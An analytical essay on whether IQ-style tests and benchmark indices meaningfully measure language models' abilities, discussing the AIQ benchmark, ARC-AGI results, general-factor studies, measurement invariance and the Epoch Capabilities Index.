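The Wechsler scale doesn't show much of models' progress because it is too easy for them in some areas and too hard in others. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, with 428 new questions in nine subtests. Its memory tasks use sequences of up to 1,600 items, compared with a maximum of nine on the Wechsler scale. The vocabulary questions focus on rare words, and the pattern puzzles add rules such as doubling and the Fibonacci sequence.

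Despite its name, the benchmark reports percentages of right answers rather than IQs. It has no human norm group, so its results can only be used to compare models with each other.

Its most useful feature is a set of 39 algebra problems that exists in two forms. One form shows balanced scales with shapes on them, and the other describes the scales in words. In a hard example, the scales give three facts:

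3 hearts = 1 rectangle + 1 triangle

2 rectangles = 2 squares + 1 heart

3 squares = 1 heart + 1 triangle

The model has to choose what would balance five rectangles. Three equations relate the four unknown weights, which fixes their ratios but not their actual values. If a heart weighs 8, a triangle weighs 13, a rectangle 11 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, so the right answer is two hearts and three triangles (16 + 39). Since the mathematics is the same in both forms, a lower score with pictures suggests that the model has trouble reading them.

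The table shows the percentage of right answers for six Gemini models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Vocabulary | Reversing a sequence | Algebra in text | Algebra in pictures | Pattern puzzles | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 95.7 | 38.9 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 28.9 | 53.1 |
| 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 55.1 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98.4 | 66.7 | 87.2 | 69.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
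| 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 69.2 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| 3.0 Flash | 98.4 | 100 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 69.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 100 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 80.0 | 79.6 |

The pattern puzzles are the most similar to Mensa Norway's. Each has five options, so guessing would give 20%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored so close to this that the difference could be luck. A Gemini model two generations later solved at least 80%.

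Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the two forms of algebra, and suspect a limit in the models' architecture that more data and computing power alone may not overcome. Their latest figures fit this explanation poorly. The gap between the two forms was 33 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21 for 2.5 Pro, but only 3 for 3.0 Flash, which is one problem out of 39. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no gap. Scores for finding what is missing from a picture improved more slowly, but still rose by 16 points between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

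The team also gave the benchmark to six OpenAI models, including the full o1, o3 and GPT-5.4. The benchmark is the broadest set of IQ-style tests anyone has given o1, but the paper presents the results only in a chart, without the numbers. It describes the OpenAI models' development in visual reasoning as similarly uneven. The smaller o1-mini has no visual scores because it could not accept images.

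### o1's other results in late 2024

Without usable battery scores for o1, the next best evidence is how it did on other kinds of test. OpenAI published these results at the launch:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Graduate-level physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
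| Graduate-level biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |

The science questions come from GPQA Diamond, on which the full o1 outscored experts with PhDs. OpenAI added that this does not mean o1 is more capable than a PhD in all respects.

o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o ranges from 30 percentage points in physics to 4 in biology. The two subjects left about the same room for improvement, so a rise in one general ability should have helped in both. More likely, the new training mainly improved long chains of calculation, which matter more in physics. People who compared replies without knowing which model had written them also preferred o1-preview for programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

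The Codeforces percentiles are relative to people who enter programming contests, so they can't be compared directly with IQ percentiles. The 62nd percentile among these contestants is a much higher standard than it would be in the general population.

The ARC-AGI grid puzzles are more similar to the Mensa test, but they have no answer options, so guessing doesn't help. ARC Prize tested the new models within a day of their release, on public puzzles and on an unpublished "semi-private" set.

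| Model | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

o1-preview solved more than three times as many unpublished puzzles as GPT-4o, which supports the view that it was better at finding rules. But it still failed on about four out of five, and on the public set it was only level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered much faster. This is a modest result for a model whose IQ-equivalent score would put it above nine people in ten.

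ARC Prize attributed the gap between these scores and o1's mathematics results to familiarity. But the scores also depend on the method. The programmer Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This approach scored 43%, more than twice o1-preview's score. GPT-4o scored 9% when ARC Prize asked it directly. ARC Prize estimated that blind search could solve at least half the puzzles without any AI.

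GPT-4 had fully solved 47 of Davis and Aaronson's 105 mathematics and science problems with one plug-in and 53 with another. Davis counted 90 right answers from o1-preview on the same problems. That count is slightly high, because he also describes mistakes in three problems that he did not list as wrong. He also tried only three of 12 similar questions and assumed that o1-preview would get the rest right by the same method. He judged o1-preview comparable on these problems to a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator.

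Most of the errors were spatial. Davis asked what an astronaut on the Moon would see during various eclipses. o1-preview was right when the astronaut stood on the near side, but gave the same answers for the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of the Earth. It also misplaced the corners of a house-shaped pentagon and treated two nuclei with the same charge as attracting each other. Davis also asked at which IQ the number of people drops most from one point to the next. The normal curve falls most steeply one standard deviation above the average, at about 115, but o1-preview gave the point where it rises most steeply, near 85.

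People who are good at matrix puzzles usually also have good spatial skills. o1-preview scored high on matrix puzzles but made errors that few strong physics students would make. Lott's descriptions can explain this, because they had already put the shapes and their positions into words.

### ARC-AGI scores in 2026

AI systems have improved greatly on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles since o1. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, at $1.87 per puzzle, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in that year's competition. The best entry scored 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. All the winning programs can run without an internet connection.

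ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as tests of passive fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. A model has to try moves, see what happens and work out what counts as winning, which no matrix puzzle requires.

Scores on the games depend strongly on the harness, the program that passes the model each new screen and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 with one setting that kept its earlier reasoning available and another that condensed the record when it grew long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

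In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it saves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning. That title overstates the harness's role, because the model still has to work out the rules of a game. But the 37-point difference is larger than the gap between many generations of models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, again with a special setup.

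### A general factor in language models

To find out whether models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and calculate the correlations between tests, as Spearman did with people. This requires scores from many models, so one model's uneven profile can't answer the question.

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected models' results on 12 tests from a public leaderboard and removed thousands of near duplicates, leaving 591 models. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

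This is partly because the tests were longer and more reliable than human ones, which raises correlations. With only the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than an IQ battery. Three measures of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test. There were no spatial tests or matrix puzzles. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

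An earlier, smaller study reached a different conclusion. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the differences between models. The factors were only moderately correlated, and models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict words worse. If a single general ability determined both skills, they would have changed in the same direction. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

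o1-preview appears in a more recent analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used 19 models with results on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. One component explained 90% of the differences. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 had 58, GPT-4o had 86, and o1-preview was at the top with 100. These numbers are positions within the sample, not IQs, but they confirm that o1-preview led on several kinds of test at once.

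Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived, accounting for 92% of the differences in 2023 and early 2024 but 64% afterwards. The later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm the change.

### Scale as a rival explanation

Tests can correlate without drawing on a shared ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Language models similarly differ widely in scale (their number of parameters and amount of training), and larger models tend to be better at everything.

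Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for scale. In Kearns's alternative model, scale influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence test scores, with some measurement error. This model fit a large set of leaderboard results better than the usual factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than a method that ignores measurement error. Kearns makes the same criticism of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which three components explain about 97% of the differences between models and the largest represents general capability.

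Ilić and Gignac's figures allow a rough check. In their data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. If two tests correlate at 0.73 with each other and each correlates at 0.54 with model size, the correlation among models of equal size is:

(0.73 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.62

The number of parameters alone explains only a small part of the pattern. To explain all of it, size would have to correlate with each test at √0.73 = 0.85. But parameters are a poor measure of scale, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a large one trained on little. A better measure might correlate with the tests at closer to 0.85.

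Progress over time has a similar effect, since newer models beat older ones on most tests. When Krakauer removed the average improvement from each benchmark, the main component still explained 77% of the differences, down from 90%. Something besides release date therefore links the scores, which could be a shared ability, the training budget, or developers training their models on the kinds of questions that leaderboards use.

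### Where matrix puzzles fit in

Even if models do have a general factor, a matrix score is a good guide to it only if matrix scores track performance on other tests. The best evidence on this comes from Haznitrama and colleagues. They first confirmed the usual result on another set of models, finding that one factor accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. They then compared models' scores on picture matrices with their average on those benchmarks and one more. The correlation was only 0.09, while the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 was 0.87.

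In people, matrix puzzles are among the best single measures of g, so a correlation near zero would be a striking difference. But the samples are tiny. The ARC-AGI-2 comparison covers six models, and its 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The researchers tested no more than ten models on the matrices, so the true correlation with general performance could be as high as 0.7. They also presented the matrices as pictures, so the result may depend more on how well the models see than on how well they reason.

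Verbalised puzzles could give a different answer. TrackingAI already has scores on them for many models on public leaderboards, so a researcher could calculate the correlation with little new testing. The offline scores would be better for this, because the leading models now score too close to the maximum on the public test.

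## Whether a score normed on people can describe a model

Giving a model an IQ-equivalent score assumes that its right answers are evidence of the same ability as a person's. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they give a test designed for one group of people to another group, such as speakers of a different language. They have worked out the conditions that must hold for the two groups' scores to be comparable, and these also apply to a model.

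### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, start from a standard equation for the answer to a single question:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the score on question i, and ξ is the trait the tester wants to measure, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The baseline α_i is the expected score for an average test-taker. The loading λ_i is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait. The error ε_i covers everything else, such as a lucky guess. A curve fits right-or-wrong questions better than this straight line, but the argument is the same.

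Measurement invariance is the condition

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of answers, y is a level of the trait and g is a group. It means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the first equation, the baselines, loadings and errors must therefore be the same in both groups.

Adding up all the questions and ignoring error gives total = A + Lξ, where A is the sum of the baselines and L the sum of the loadings. Suppose that A is 18 and L is 5 for people, which is close to the earlier estimate for the public test. Suppose also that a group of models has practised the common rules so much that A is 24, while the trait makes less difference and L is only 2 (invented figures). A person and a model each get 25 right answers:

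person: ξ = (25 − 18) / 5 = 1.4

model: ξ = (25 − 24) / 2 = 0.5

The conversion table gives both the person and the model an IQ of 121, but the model's level of the trait corresponds to an IQ of about 108. Suppose both then take a test of unfamiliar problems on which people and models with trait level ξ average 10 + 4ξ correct answers. The person should get 15.6 right and the model 12, but anyone who relied on the model's IQ of 121 would expect 15.6 from it too. The table can also underestimate the model, for example if Lott's descriptions were harder to follow than the pictures.

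Sühr and colleagues compared loadings on a personality questionnaire. One statement, about being inventive, had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4. But runs of a single model differ mostly by chance, so a weak loading is expected and is little evidence of how models differ.

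*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins (2026)* compares four models that answered a 44-item personality questionnaire while simulating people with given demographic profiles. Between any two models, 16 to 22 items differed significantly in their loadings, which measure how strongly each item reflects the trait it is meant to test. So even two models' scores may not be comparable with each other. To check this for matrix puzzles, TrackingAI could analyse many models' answers to each puzzle, and Mensa Norway could supply people's answers for comparison.

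### Time, memory and the missing machines

Mensa Norway's 25-minute limit lowers the human baseline, because some people run out of time on puzzles they could have solved. An equivalent limit for a model is hard to determine. o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per ARC-AGI puzzle. At that pace, the test's 35 puzzles would take nearly two and a half hours one after another, but a developer's servers can work on all of them at once.

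*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, whose slow speech equipment would have severely handicapped him on a conventional test. An examiner could give him more time, knowing that the time limit was not meant to measure speed of speech. Nobody knows which adjustments would make the conditions equivalent for a model.

Memory is a similar problem, since a reasoning model can write down rules that a person has to keep in mind. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do? (2026)*, a study of deliberately confusing computer code, found that extra memory load had a negligible effect on models, but that they failed when they had to carry out the logic. The hardest matrix puzzles may therefore measure a somewhat different mix of abilities in models than in people.

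The psychologist Chris Chapman (2023), in *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results*, adds that under test manuals, the norms apply only when standard procedures are followed, and that the manuals warn about prior exposure. Chapman compares giving a model an IQ to calling an airliner athletic because it covers 26 miles in three minutes. The comparison is a good warning against reading a human trait into a result, but o1 did solve the puzzles, just as the airliner does cover the distance.

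The norm group also contains no machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, consider the idea of an average machine ridiculous, because machines have no natural population and a programmer can make a machine that fails easy questions and solves hard ones. A norm group of models would give unstable results. With 25 right answers, o1 would have been at the top in September 2024 and well below the leaders in 2026.

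### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If a test works the same way for people and models, questions that are hard for people should also be hard for models. *The Shared Word (2026)* examines this with 200 Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human judgments were right. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. That alone does not show that different puzzles are hard for the model, since a stronger solver would also solve puzzles that people got wrong.

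Models and people find some of the same questions difficult, but the overlap is well short of what a common IQ scale requires. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* found that the accuracy of four small reasoning models correlated with people's at between 0.30 and 0.47 across tasks, and that the correlation was close to zero for models without reasoning training. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that models can reproduce much of the human order of difficulty, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests.

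Even when models and people show a similar pattern of scores, the causes can differ. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures (2024)* describes models' results on Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Like Brazilian students, the models did worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in other subjects. The researchers thought the models struggled with multi-step reasoning, and considered it unrealistic to attribute their scores to the same factors as the students'.

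### The program that passed IQ tests in 2003

In February 2011, after IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI developers to submit their programs to IQ tests. He doubted that anyone would take it up soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that a student project had done something similar eight years earlier.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that identified the type of question from keywords and then applied a fixed method. For a number sequence, it checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, were multiplied by a constant, or followed another common pattern. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Where it had no method, the researchers gave it the average score from guessing.

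The program averaged 96 on 12 tests, close to the human average of 100. It averaged 105.5 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four, with scores from 59 to 108 on those four. Sanghi and Dowe also had to rewrite most of the questions in a form the program could read. The program had no method for matrix puzzles, so on Mensa Norway's test the same scoring rule would have given it 63.5, the score for guessing.

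Sanghi and Dowe also anticipated the problem with Lott's method. They thought that describing a picture puzzle in symbols might leave the program too little to solve.

A later, even more specialised Swedish program scored an IQ of at least 150 on number sequences, according to Innovations Report's *Computer programmes that think like humans*. A companion program for matrix puzzles scored 100. A person with an IQ of 150 on number sequences would probably be good at many other things, but the Swedish program could only continue sequences.

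These programs show that a high IQ score doesn't always indicate general ability. o1 is very different from them, since nobody wrote it a procedure for matrix puzzles and it also did well in mathematics, physics and programming. Those other results are needed to judge how general its ability is, because its IQ score would be the same whether that ability was general or narrow.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo considered IQ tests better than most alternatives. But they objected to assuming that a test closely related to g, the general factor, in people is also closely related to it in machines. Completing a series is a good measure of g in people, but it is easy to program. People can read distorted letters with almost no thought, which the programs of the time could not do. Choosing only questions that machines fail would not help, because the test would then only distinguish people from current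 machines.

They wanted universal tests, suitable for people, animals and machines, with difficulty defined mathematically instead of by how many people fail. An early version, the C-test, rated a sequence's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that could generate it. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the 2003 program did slightly better than people on this test too. Evidently, a specialised program can still score well when difficulty is precisely defined.

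### An "ontological error"

Sühr and colleagues object more strongly, calling it an "ontological error" to read a model's scores on human tests as human traits. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, a trait such as intelligence might not exist in models in the same form, and even if it did, the questions might not measure it.

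*From Prompts to Constructs (2025)* uses the term "measurement phantoms" for regularities in language that researchers mistake for psychological traits. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology (2025)* advises rewriting human tests for models and comparing differently worded versions to detect memorised answers.

Sühr and colleagues are right that anyone who claims a test measures the same trait in models as in people has to show it. But their own measurements concern personality, and for ability tests they mainly show that this evidence is missing. The heart monitor is also an imperfect comparison, because a model can demonstrably find the rule in a new puzzle. It is uncertain how much else that ability implies about the model.

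They also warn that such scores encourage misplaced trust. They point to the publicity about GPT-4 passing the bar exam, after which an American judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI. The danger is plausible, though they give no evidence that the lawyers had relied on the exam result.

### The case for using the tests

An IQ score is easier for most people to interpret than 25 right answers out of 35, because they know that the average IQ is 100. Lott used the scale mainly to compare chatbots with each other and with a random guesser, and to track progress from one model to the next. For these uses, the test has to work similarly across models, but it does not have to measure the same trait in models and people.

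Sühr and colleagues summarise a related argument by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks in general. Hardt attributes much of the progress in machine learning to the rule that any method is acceptable if it improves the result on a shared test. The rule requires no theory of what the test measures, and it works because model rankings often carry over to other data and tasks. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt image tests, the models' accuracy changed considerably, but their order stayed the same.

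By Hardt's standard, o1's lead over its rivals is more informative than its score of 120. In April 2025, four models ranked in the same order on the public and offline tests, which supports this. The two orders would match by chance only one time in 24, although agreement is fairly easy to get when both tests consist of matrix puzzles.

Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for ranking models only if the models were trained on the same data. Commercial models are trained on different data, so their ranking on one test may not hold on another. Comparisons between models and people are even less reliable, because a person's education is very different from a model's training data.

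### Whether the scores predict anything

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts other results, such as success at school or work. Researchers can check it for models too.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, October 2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. Seventeen models answered questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advised on moral dilemmas. The study excluded one model because it followed the instructions for these tasks too poorly.

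Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other roughly as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the practical tasks were weakly positive or negative, and models with the lowest sexism or racism scores tended to behave worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

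Little of this carries over to ability tests. A questionnaire collects opinions, and developers train models to reject offensive statements, so a model can choose the acceptable answer without behaving accordingly. To choose the right answer to a matrix puzzle, a model has to solve the puzzle, remember the answer or guess. But the study does show that a model's scores can agree with each other, as people's would, and still fail to predict its behaviour. An IQ-equivalent score therefore needs separate evidence that it predicts behaviour.

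Broad sets of ability tests have good evidence of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and compared that score with the model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The 18 single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, and some had no predictive value. A test with only one kind of question, like Mensa Norway's, may therefore predict much less than a broad collection.

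### AI IQ

Ryan Shea's website AI IQ keeps the familiar scale but works from benchmarks instead of an IQ test. A model's IQ is the plain average of four scores:

IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4

The abstract score comes from the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The other three scores include results on research-level mathematics, programming tasks and graduate science questions. According to VentureBeat, the site limits how much a model can gain from benchmarks that are easy or prone to contamination, and lowers the score when results are missing.

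These precautions make it harder to inflate a ranking, but they do not provide a norm group. Almost everyone would score zero on research-level mathematics, so testing a sample of the general public could not show which result corresponds to an IQ of 130. Shea set the curves by hand, so a score of 100 reflects a judgement about difficulty rather than a measured average. GPT-4 Turbo scores about 75 on the site, but it scored 136 for verbal comprehension on the Wechsler scale.

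The site's launch in May 2026 caused a dispute on social media. Thibaut Mélen, a technology commentator, found progress much easier to understand on this scale than in another giant table. The account AI Deeply called the scores nonsense because AI is "far too jagged", meaning that models do very well at some tasks and badly at others. Another user complained that Shea had not explained how he created or checked the curves. VentureBeat noted that the site shows the shapes of the curves but not the exact formulas or the raw data.

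The average is a convenient summary, but a model with four scores of 125 gets the same IQ as one with two scores of 150 and two of 100, although they suit different work. The four separate scores give a reader more information.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI compares models with each other and leaves people out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the method used by Ho and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

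expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers.

For ARC-AGI, D is 145.4 and α is 0.21. Epoch AI gives o1-preview an ECI of 135.8, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(0.21 × 9.6)), or about 12%. But o1-preview solved 18% of ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, so the formula is only approximately right for a single benchmark.

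The ECI scale is arbitrary, so o1-preview's 136 can't be read as an IQ. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and it calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves. If it had chosen 30 and 50, o1-preview would have 36. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4o had 129 at its release, and the full o1 had 143. The 90% ranges for o1-preview (132 to 139) and the full o1 (141 to 144) do not overlap, so the index separates two models that the public test could not.

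The index also assumes a form of measurement invariance, in which each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which would raise a model's score on the index without a matching rise in its general ability.

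Comparing the ECI with TrackingAI's public-test scores gives some idea of how closely scores on matrix puzzles track general performance. The ECI values are rounded, and GPT-4's range covers several versions.

| Model | Public test | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 122–126 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 129 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 133 |
| o1-preview | 120 | 136 |
| o3 | 136 | 147 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 141 | 153 |
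| GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 159 |

All eight models rank in the same order on both measures, which is better support for the public test than one would expect given that it lacks a proper norm group. Much of the agreement probably reflects general progress over two years. The rankings can differ for models released within a few months of each other. In spring 2026, Grok-4.20 scored 145 on the public test and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 130, but GPT-5.5 Pro led by almost ten points on the index.
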